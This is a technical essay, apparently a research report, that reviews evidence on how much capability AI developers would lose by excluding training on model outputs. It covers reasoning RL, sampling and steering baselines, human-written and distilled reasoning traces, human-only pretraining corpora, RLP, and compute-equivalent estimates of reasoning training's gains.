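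A surprising share of the gain came from the opening word "Alright". The RL model usually began with it, and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Substituting the RL model's tokens at later positions added another 5.2 points, for a total of 18.4%. Using the base model's own preferred tokens at the same kind of position brought the score to only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit depended on the RL model's choices. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce that benefit.

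This experiment supports the view that RL mostly redirects skills the base model already has. The method does not let developers skip RL, because it runs the RL model at every step. Using the opening word requires no second model, but the researchers found that word by reading the RL model's responses.

Steering can hide the same dependence. To steer a model, a developer adds a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it writes. Du and colleagues steered a base model towards patterns that RL had strengthened, and estimate that this recovered about 80% of RL's gain. Accuracy under strict formatting rules rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model, but accuracy under lenient rules changed only modestly. Most of what steering recovered was therefore the answer format. They also identified patterns that the model needed for arithmetic reasoning, but adding those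 to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite a more favourable interpretation from Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that the base model already has.

| Method | What it needs at run time | Did the experiment depend on an RL-trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, keeping a correct one | a verifier for each new problem | no |
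| Majority vote | many samples with comparable answers | no |
| Sharpened sampling | the base model's probabilities and many rewrites | no |
| Forced opening word | one word | yes, to find the word |
| Steering | patterns found by comparing the base model with its RL versions | yes, to find the patterns |
| Token substitution | both models at every step | yes, throughout |

A developer that has never run RL can use the methods in the first three rows. Of these, only sampling with a verifier comes close to RL on hard problems, and it works only where a verifier exists.

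### Twenty steps in a row

*ProRL*, a 2025 NVIDIA study that Du and colleagues cite, makes the strongest claim that RL creates ability. It reports that after prolonged RL, models solved problems that the base model had failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. But its pass@k curves stop at k = 256, and a base model can have all the necessary skills and still fail 256 times.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and all of them have to be right. If the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.1^20, or one in 10^20. A million attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. To someone looking only at finished tasks, this ability would seem new, even though RL made the model more reliable at steps it could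 already do 10% of the time.

Both descriptions are correct, but for a developer deciding whether to give up RL, success on the whole task matters more. No practical number of attempts at the whole task would recover the lost ability. With a verifier that could check each step, the developer could repeat each one until it came out right, which would take about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all. But most long tasks come with a check only on the final result.

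RL with a reward for the final result faces the same obstacle, because at a success rate of one in 10^20 it would have no successes to reinforce. It would have to start with shorter tasks. A two-step task succeeds 1% of the time at the starting rate, which gives RL some successes to reinforce. Once each step succeeds 80% of the time, the 20-step task succeeds about 1.2% of the time and can supply useful training examples. If this is how prolonged RL works, its results depend heavily on having problems of the right difficulty at each stage.

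### Small models with known training data

Researchers can't easily tell what a commercial base model has already learned, because its training data are vast and mostly secret. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then described it as a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations set the difficulty. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

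The researchers pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on 200,000 samples from one of several difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found with commercial models. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the RL data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gains were about 42 points. The base model almost never solved the longest problems even with 128 attempts, so RL did more than make the model reliable on problems it already solved often.

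In another experiment, RL could not make up for missing knowledge. During pretraining, the models learned long calculations in one kind of story and saw little or nothing of a second kind. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. When simple two-operation examples of the second kind made up 1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations. A skill that is rare in a real corpus could easily fall below such a threshold.

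In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a program can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. RL then rewarded the models for solving puzzles. Fine-tuning also relied on model outputs, because a pretrained chess model had generated the continuations.

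On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the fine-tuned model. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability to among the model's top three choices. But sometimes it made a wrong top choice even more likely while the correct move remained unlikely. Raising the old probabilities to a power, as sharpened sampling does, reproduced RL's changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied greatly between positions.

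A move with a probability just under 5% is rare but still occurs. A 4% move would turn up at least once in 16 samples about half the time, but a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would be solved only about once in 16,000 attempts. The chess result is therefore good evidence that RL does more than sharpen every choice equally, but weaker evidence that RL invents moves.

The overall scores look less impressive than the individual discoveries. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Only the 20-million-parameter model improved clearly on pass@16, rising sharply early in RL and then more slowly. Shen and colleagues attribute the limited gains to hard puzzles, where newly favoured wrong moves offset some of the newly found right ones.

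They also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share for RL that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Pretraining had to come first because RL made slow progress from a weak starting point, but further pretraining then brought diminishing gains. If the same pattern holds for large language models, skipping RL will lose more performance as budgets grow. In a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also led to better scores after RL and faster improvement during it, but the researchers did not test the best division of computation in that experiment.

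### Why the experiments disagree

Most of these results are consistent with each other once we consider what the base model could do before RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes how often the model produces a complete solution from whether it can carry out the individual skills that the solution requires.

| Before RL | Likely effect of RL | Experimental examples | Could sampling replace RL? |
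|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions turn up in a feasible number of attempts | makes success more reliable, with little gain at large k | the 29 GSM8K problems; easy chess puzzles | yes, with a verifier |
| The skills are there, but complete solutions are very rare | can add new combinations if training finds some successes | arithmetic just beyond the pretraining range | rarely, without a check on each step |
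| Some of the skills are missing | little or no improvement | stories that pretraining barely covered | no |

The benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used mostly belong in the first row, since web pages contain a lot of school and competition mathematics. *ProRL* reports its most striking gains on problems where the base model had little success, and those problems are nearer the second row. Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured.

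RL does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu cites an experiment in which models learned functions f and g separately, and RL then taught them to compute f(g(x)). But in his own tests with three small language models, some models that could reliably apply every skill still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of fine-tuning on worked examples of combining the skills gave them occasional successes, and RL then produced large gains. A developer could in principle commission such examples from people instead of using a model's, but under any of the three exclusion rules it couldn't then run the RL needed for those gains.

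The order of training may also matter. Qu cites work in which fine-tuning followed by RL narrowed the range of a model's answers, while RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed could therefore come from particular training recipes rather than a permanent limit of RL.

### How much of the ability comes from imitation?

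Some AI safety researchers make the broader claim that language models still get most of their ability from imitation, meaning training to predict existing text in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. On this view, RL makes an important but comparatively small adjustment, mainly by improving the model's judgement about when to use methods it has already learned. A model can easily copy backtracking, for example, but can't easily learn from other people's finished solutions when to do it.

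*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that RL gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. This is one argument that RL brings out ability the base model already has. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so predicting a token can teach an untrained model at most about that much. Later in pretraining, when the model can already predict most of the text, the figure is nearer 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit on average from an entire response, and it reaches that maximum only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is about 0.47 bits.

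A 10,000-token chain of thought therefore supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token task with tools supplies less than 0.000001. R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses could supply at most about 5.3 million bits of reward information. At 3 bits each, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model would supply about 44 trillion bits, about 8 million times as much, although RL added 4% to the cost of training.

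A second argument is based on "bits of selection", the number of times that training doubles the probability of success. Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce that answer once in 10^100 attempts. If imitation raises the success rate to 0.1%, it supplies about 322 bits. If RL then raises the rate to 90%, it supplies about 10 more. By this count, imitation supplies about 97% of the total.

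Supporters also point out that people can still read most chains of thought. RL rewards the final answer and usually gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, so if RL had thoroughly remade these models, their reasoning should have drifted much further from ordinary language. R1-Zero's reasoning drifted somewhat, mixing Chinese and English, but it remained recognizable as language. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model could reason in new ways and still write in familiar words, as mathematicians do.

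The main objection to both calculations is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining encode details such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment, while whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task. The Oxford Martin essay makes this point itself and adds that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A general habit, such as checking an answer before giving it, might take few bits to specify and still improve thousands of answers.

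Counting bits of selection has a similar weakness. In the example, a model that writes fluent English but gets the answer right only once in a million attempts already has 312 of the 322 bits. Most of those bits reflect the ability to write language rather than random characters, which nobody proposes to give up. The last 10 bits separate a model that is nearly useless for the task from one that usually succeeds. Longer tasks can also require many more bits from RL. In the 20-step example, raising the success rate from one in 10^20 to 36% takes about 65 bits.

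Developers' spending supports the same conclusion. A company has reason to move money from RL to pretraining if an extra dollar of pretraining would bring more benefit. So if developers continue to spend heavily on RL, they presumably find that additional RL improves the abilities they care about at least as much as additional pretraining would. Imitation could still have supplied most of the ability so far, because pretraining now has strongly diminishing returns. For an exclusion rule, what matters is how much RL adds to the pretraining a developer would do anyway.

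The Oxford Martin essay suggests that RL's low information rate makes its gains narrow. A model may improve greatly on the tasks it is trained on but little elsewhere, whereas larger pretraining runs used to bring unexpected abilities across many subjects. The Magistral experiments are partial evidence against this, since RL on code also improved mathematics. But the two subjects have much in common, and instruction following barely improved.

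"Imitation" can also mean learning from a model rather than from people. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on solutions written by an RL-trained model. The training method was imitation, but much of the skill in those solutions came from RL. Supporters of the argument accept that such cases should count as RL. A developer using the argument to support exclusion would also have to separate out the synthetic text in pretraining, because training on that text also imitates a model.

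All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters from the early months of reasoning RL. The later experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the two studies that controlled pretraining most closely used artificial arithmetic and chess. RL on long tasks with tools could behave differently, because the model receives new information from its environment during each attempt. Yue and colleagues name longer RL and interaction over many turns as possible ways past the limits they found. A direct test would be to sample a current base model thousands of times on problems that only its RL version solves at the first attempt. Outside researchers could run this test on at least one recent model, Nemotron 3 Super, because its checkpoints are public.

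## What could replace a model's own outputs?

Sampling from a base model and steering it, without further training, recover little of what RL adds on hard problems unless a verifier can pick out good samples. A developer that stopped training on its own models' outputs would therefore want other training text. It could pay people to write out their reasoning, train on the outputs of another developer's model, or use more ordinary human text. Lineage exclusion allows all three options, but total exclusion rules out using another developer's model.

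### Reasoning written by people

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They collected two sets of solutions to 50 hard mathematics problems, one from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the other from volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests. They asked the volunteers to record their thinking in great detail and not to imitate a reasoning model. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 contest problems from 2024 and 2025.

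| Training data | Examples | Score, one attempt | Score, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's solutions | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| People's solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| People's solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Solutions by an ordinary chat model | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| None (20 QwQ solutions in the prompt) | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |

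Training the model on people's solutions worked about as well as giving it a good prompt. Training it on just 20 of QwQ's solutions brought it to 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice its size.

The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length explains little of the gap. Correctness doesn't explain it either, because 50 QwQ solutions with wrong final answers raised the score to 21.2%. Deleting phrases such as "but wait" from QwQ's text also made little difference. Du and colleagues suspect the gap comes from how the reasoning unfolds.

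People usually write a solution after they have found it, so they leave out failed approaches and often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it. A reasoning model writes while it is still searching for a solution. It might derive that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

The volunteers tried to make their solutions more like this. Their second version had headings that marked obstacles and new attempts, the third added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. None of these versions beat the first. One possible reason is that a writer who adds a false start afterwards already knows that the approach fails, so the text may not show how someone would notice. Recordings of people thinking aloud while they solve a problem might work better, but the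 study did not include any.

R1-Zero's success left open whether long human solutions, with false starts included, could teach a model to reason. This experiment comes close to testing that. The human solutions didn't work, but there were only 50, written by several people with different styles. The researchers remain optimistic that carefully prepared human solutions could work. Model size also matters, since even QwQ's solutions failed to help models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. QwQ and Qwen2.5 come from the same developer, so QwQ's text may have been unusually easy for the base model to learn from, and lineage exclusion would forbid that developer from using it.

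In a later comparison, *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models from several developers on either human solutions or solutions by Google's Gemma-2-27B. The human solutions came with standard benchmarks, including MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The researchers also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything.

| Trained model and test | Human | Human, paraphrased | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong |
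|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Gemma's text helped the Llama and Qwen models too, so a developer can get this benefit without using its own outputs. Paraphrasing recovered at least half of the gain in every row, and for the 9-billion-parameter model it worked better than Gemma's own solutions. A developer under lineage exclusion could therefore pay people to solve problems and have another developer's model reword their solutions, though total exclusion would forbid the rewording.

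Chandra and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, think training on human solutions works less well because those solutions are further from what the model would write. At the start of training on MATH, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct Gemma solutions. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because training on solutions that Gemma had deliberately filled with errors cut accuracy to 8%, even though the starting loss on them was only 0.59.

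The scores are also each model's best from any point in training, which inflates all of them. People wrote the benchmark solutions as answers, not as records of their thinking, so these experiments don't measure what a developer could gain by paying people to write down how they work through problems.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 model-written reasoning solutions. Having experts write them instead would cost roughly $60 million, assuming each solution took two hours and experts earned $50 an hour. By comparison, R1-Zero's entire RL run cost about $202,000. The writing would take 1.2 million hours, or about 600 people working full time for a year. Experts in medicine or law would probably charge far more than $50 an hour.

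A company that spends billions of dollars a year on research computing could afford to pay people to write solutions. The greater difficulty is that solutions, as people now write them, don't seem to teach long reasoning. They also stay the same as the model improves, while RL keeps producing new text that reflects the model's current mistakes.

### Another developer's outputs

Copying another developer's reasoning model is much cheaper and has a better track record. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists four public collections of reasoning traces for this purpose: Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts.

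Some of these collections are small. The s1K set has about 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, and Du and colleagues report that the resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. LIMO, another 2025 project, reached a similar conclusion about small, carefully chosen sets. Another team collected a much larger set, with 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems, and used it to win a prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Sky-T1's developers put their training budget at $450, though neither they nor the other groups had to pay for training the teacher models.

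Yue and colleagues compared distillation from R1 with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that distillation added abilities that RL did not. But R1 is nearly 100 times the size of that base model, so the comparison partly measures the effect of access to a better model.

Distillation also has fewer requirements for the training problems. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), RL applied directly to a base model typically takes thousands of training steps and tens of thousands of problems, which the developer has to match to the model's ability. The paper's distillation set used problems from one source and responses from one reasoning model, with no filtering.

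The advantage is less clear for larger models. In Mistral's experiments, RL alone did about as well overall as fine-tuning on traces, and RL still improved a model that had already been trained on R1's solutions. So a developer that used only another developer's traces would probably miss some of RL's benefit.

This substitute satisfies lineage exclusion only because someone else has trained a model on its own outputs. R1's traces are good because DeepSeek ran RL. If every developer adopted lineage exclusion, the existing traces would remain available, but nobody could produce better ones this way. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because a model may treat its own predictions as correlated with those of similar models.

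A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, though it could copy rivals in subjects where they are ahead. It could also train on a weaker model's text after filtering it, since phi-4 beat its teacher on some tests after training on filtered and revised text. But filtering out wrong answers doesn't add reasoning that the teacher never produces. In the 50-problem study, all 4,953 chat-model solutions were correct, yet training on them didn't teach the base model to reason at length.

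Developers also hide many of the best traces. *Learning to Reason* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 don't show users the full reasoning they do before answering, and that outsiders gained access to long traces when developers openly released DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The paper used traces from both to fine-tune 12-billion-parameter models.

*TraceForge* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct reasoning traces when a model's own are hidden. It trains a generator on 10,000 conversations from one model family to write reasoning that leads to a given answer. The generator then writes the missing reasoning for another model's answers. A judge model estimated the probability that the family had written each trace, and the average was 0.54 for the generator's traces and 0.66 for genuine ones. This measured style, not whether the reasoning was correct. If the student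 model belongs to the same family, the method brings the developer's own outputs back into training, because the generator learns to imitate that family's traces.

Terms of use also restrict training on other companies' outputs. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers barred commercial frontier models from writing the assistant replies in its training data and used open-weight models instead. An audit of one version's fine-tuning data nevertheless found text from frontier models in two places. In one of them, the model had written only the user's side of the conversations, which the rule allowed. The project also used scanned text transcribed by a model whose licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. A developer relying on other companies' outputs would have to track the sources and licence terms of far more text.

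### Training on human text alone

The third option is to leave out machine-generated text and spend the money on more human text and computation. Three models come close to this, but none comes with a controlled comparison that varies only the machine-generated text.

| Model | Training text | Compared with | Main reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (7B, 2025) | openly licensed, avoids model-written datasets | models of the same size and token budget | older rivals; licence limits; repeated data |
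| Mistral Small 3 (24B, 2025) | no synthetic data, according to Mistral | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B | data undisclosed; Mistral ran the tests |
| talkie base model (13B, 2026) | English text from before 1931 | the same architecture trained on modern web text | no modern knowledge; scanning errors |

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and code. They avoided datasets written by language models because the copyright status of such text is unsettled, not because of any safety concern. The collection probably still contains some machine-generated text, since it includes web pages and online discussions from as late as 2024.

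They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size and token budget, such as the original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on code and academic knowledge, but worse on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. The second was competitive with Llama 2.

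These results are encouraging for training on openly licensed text but show little about the value of machine-generated text. The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, when developers also pretrained mostly on human writing. A newer model, Qwen3 8B, beat both Comma models on most benchmarks, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as the smaller Comma run. Kandpal and colleagues warn that such a gap rules out a reliable comparison.

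Comma's developers also had much less text than total exclusion would leave. After filtering, they had about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, and they repeated many sources six times to reach 1 trillion. For the longer run they used the same mixture twice, so the model was trained on some sources up to 16 times. A developer under total exclusion could still use copyrighted human writing wherever the law allowed. If it had to pay the writers, the cost would be billions of dollars even at low wages, according to estimates cited by Kandpal and colleagues.

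Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (January 2025) makes the strongest claim that a commercial model can perform well without training on its own outputs. It reports that the model was "neither trained with RL nor synthetic data" and performs on par with Llama 3.3 70B. That model has almost three times as many parameters and belongs to a family that Meta fine-tuned partly on its own models' filtered outputs. In Mistral's tests, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 3 was competitive with the larger open models in code, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

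If the description is accurate, a developer at the start of 2025 could build a good general assistant without deliberately using model-written text. But Mistral does not define "synthetic data" or mention trying to remove chatbot text from web pages. Even without RL, the model could still have had preference training on pairs of its own responses. The amount of training text and computation is unknown, so Mistral may have used more of both to make up for the lack of synthetic data.

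Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501* gives the base model's scores as 80.7% on MMLU and 46.0% on MATH. At least one entry in the card may be a copying error, since it lists TriviaQA twice with different scores and gives GSM8K exactly the same score as MMLU, 80.73%.

The comparison with Llama also doesn't show what RL adds. When Mistral announced Mistral Small 3, it described the model as earlier in the production process than DeepSeek-R1 and recommended it as a base for adding reasoning. After training with RL alone, Small 3 scored far higher on the AIME 2024 math exam than Mistral Medium 3, which had no such training. The case for doing without model-written text is therefore much stronger for an ordinary assistant than for a reasoning model.

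The base version of talkie is the 2026 model most clearly separated from machine-written text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it only on text from before 1931, when no language model existed, although some later material leaked in. Willison (2026) reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

According to Particle News' *talkie a 13b vintage ai trained on pre 1931 texts*, talkie scores below an identical model trained on modern web text but keeps pace on basic language understanding and numeracy. Much of the gap must come from missing modern knowledge and from errors in scanned pages. In the developers' tests, models trained on ordinary scanned text reached about 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. So talkie's scores can't be used to estimate how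 much capability a developer with modern text would lose by excluding all model outputs from training.

Even this project used model outputs to make a usable assistant. The developers drew the first instruction examples from old reference works. But according to the description of *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a copy of the base model, they then put the chat version through online preference training, in which the model writes responses and another language model judges them. All three exclusion rules forbid that step.

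### Rewarding thoughts that predict human text

Human text can also serve as the source of the reward in RL. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an existing document, and rewarded the thought if it made the prediction better. For a thought c_t at position t, the reward is

r(c_t) = log p_θ(x_t | x_<t, c_t) − log p_φ(x_t | x_<t).

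Here x_t is the token that actually comes next and x_<t is the text before it. The first term comes from the current model after writing the thought. The second comes from a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model, which predicts the token without a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is about −0.69.

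The method needs no verifier or answer key, so a developer can use it on any text. In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for one randomly chosen position in each document. As in GRPO, training made the better thoughts in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. This training applied only to the thought tokens, and the experiments included no ordinary next-token training.

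The table gives average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks. The baseline for the smaller model is ordinary pretraining on the same text. The baseline for the larger model is a version trained on about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary text, while RLP used only 250 million tokens. "Further training" means SFT on OpenThoughts followed by reasoning RL.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | RLP | Ordinary, then further training | RLP, then further training |
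|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The larger model's gain of 18.5 points shrinks to 2.8 after further training. Much of the original gain may have come from presenting answers properly. The base model scored only 54% on MMLU after training on 20 trillion tokens, and conventional further training without RLP raised that to 74%. RLP lowered the model's score on one mathematics contest from 70.6% to 57.2%, though the RLP version scored higher there after further training. When the researchers sampled answers to the science questions instead of always choosing the most probable token, the RLP version ended 2 points behind.

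The smaller model gives better evidence that the method helps. Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared runs that used equal computation. Trained on one collection of reasoning text, the model scored 43.4 after RLP on 170 million tokens and 38.0 after ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. RLP on ordinary web pages reached 42.1, so the gain did not depend on specially prepared reasoning data. However, these are small models, and Qwen3's own pretraining probably included model-written text.

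RLP violates all of the exclusion rules. Even if humans wrote all the documents, the model being trained writes the thoughts, and training reinforces them. Using a frozen copy to write the thoughts wouldn't help, because the method needs fresh samples as the model changes.

It may still be easier to reconcile with the safety argument than reasoning RL is. The token that determines the reward already exists, so no thought can change it, and a thought gets no reward for making later parts of the document easier to predict. Within a thought, though, early tokens still get credit for leading to useful later ones, as in reasoning RL. A developer worried mainly about models that steer their own future data might accept that compromise, but would need a different rule from the three considered here.

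## How much capability would be lost under each exclusion rule?

Published comparisons of frontier models weren't designed to test exclusion rules, so any estimate of the loss is indirect. The best starting point is the gain from reasoning training, because all three rules forbid reasoning RL and outsiders can compare models with and without it. Early comparisons suggest that reasoning training improves a model about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, or roughly 10 to 17 months of progress at recent rates. The loss could be much larger for a developer with no substitute for the forbidden training, and much smaller for one that can train on another model's reasoning.

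### Reasoning training measured in pretraining compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, or what it is worth in extra pretraining compute. Their main comparison was between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, its likely predecessor:

1. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
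2. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of pretraining compute.
3. They found the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. They divided that amount by the compute used to train the non-reasoning model.

In its simplest form, such a curve is

s(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (log10 C − m))),

where s is the score as a fraction, C is the compute, m sets the position of the curve and k its steepness. If the non-reasoning model lies on the curve with a score of s_0, and the reasoning model scores s_1, the gain G follows from

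log10 G = [ln(s_1 / (1 − s_1)) − ln(s_0 / (1 − s_0))] / k.

Suppose reasoning training raises a score from 50% to 80%, which makes the bracket about 1.39. The gain is then about 10x if k is 1.4 and nearly 100x if k is 0.7. Halving the steepness, k, squares the gain, so the result is very sensitive to a curve that Ho and Berg had to fit to only a few models.

Ho and Berg found a gain of roughly 9x on the science questions of GPQA Diamond for o1-high, which is o1 on its longest thinking setting. They repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models and with two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than their counterparts.

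The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimate is also probably biased low. Later models in a family usually have better training methods as well as more compute, and the fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute. This overstates the effect of compute and so understates how much of it would be needed to match o1.

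The gain also varies widely by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a benchmark for creative fiction. OpenAI also reported minimal gains from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

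A plausible reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story. However, reasoning models did better than GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, so this does not explain every case. The list of benchmarks is also biased towards tasks with clear answers. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that compiles comparisons of o1 with earlier models, warns that researchers tend to test areas where they expect improvement and may not report failures. The 10x figure is therefore better evidence about mathematics and science questions than about everything a model does.

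### Training versus longer thinking

Reasoning models score better partly because they write much more before they answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, separated this effect from the rest of the gain in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He used the same two Claude models and Epoch's data.

Anthropic lets users choose how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks. When Ord plotted the model's score against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line. Extending the line down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers estimates what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score at that length. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training when output length is held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking.

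| Test | Training at a fixed length (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to training and about half to longer thinking. They treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off as the result of training alone, but in that mode it still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord's method corrects for this, so it better measures what training does at a fixed length. The method is weaker on Mock AIME, where a straight trend line can't hold for scores near 0%. Ord found that a curved line made the gain from training larger there, though still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

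A developer that skipped reasoning RL could not keep most of the benefit just by letting its model write for longer, because training made the long reasoning useful. Ord describes RL as teaching the model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. The earlier experiments with ordinary models support this, since neither majority voting nor sharpened sampling came close to RL on AIME. An exclusion rule can therefore remove both parts of the gain, lowering the score on MATH level 5 by 34 points rather than 6.

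Longer thinking is probably also the easier part to copy. Twenty solutions from a reasoning model were enough to get a 32-billion-parameter base model to reason at length, while human-written solutions were not. If this holds for larger models, a developer could still recover much of this larger part under narrow or lineage exclusion, but not under total exclusion. This is an inference from small experiments, and nobody has tested it on a frontier model.

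### Would more RL make the loss larger?

How much capability would be lost depends on how quickly RL's benefits diminish. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that they diminish very quickly, and that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer a question) takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. In general, an improvement that takes I times more inference compute takes I² times more RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3 fits this rule, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute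 grew 10,000-fold.

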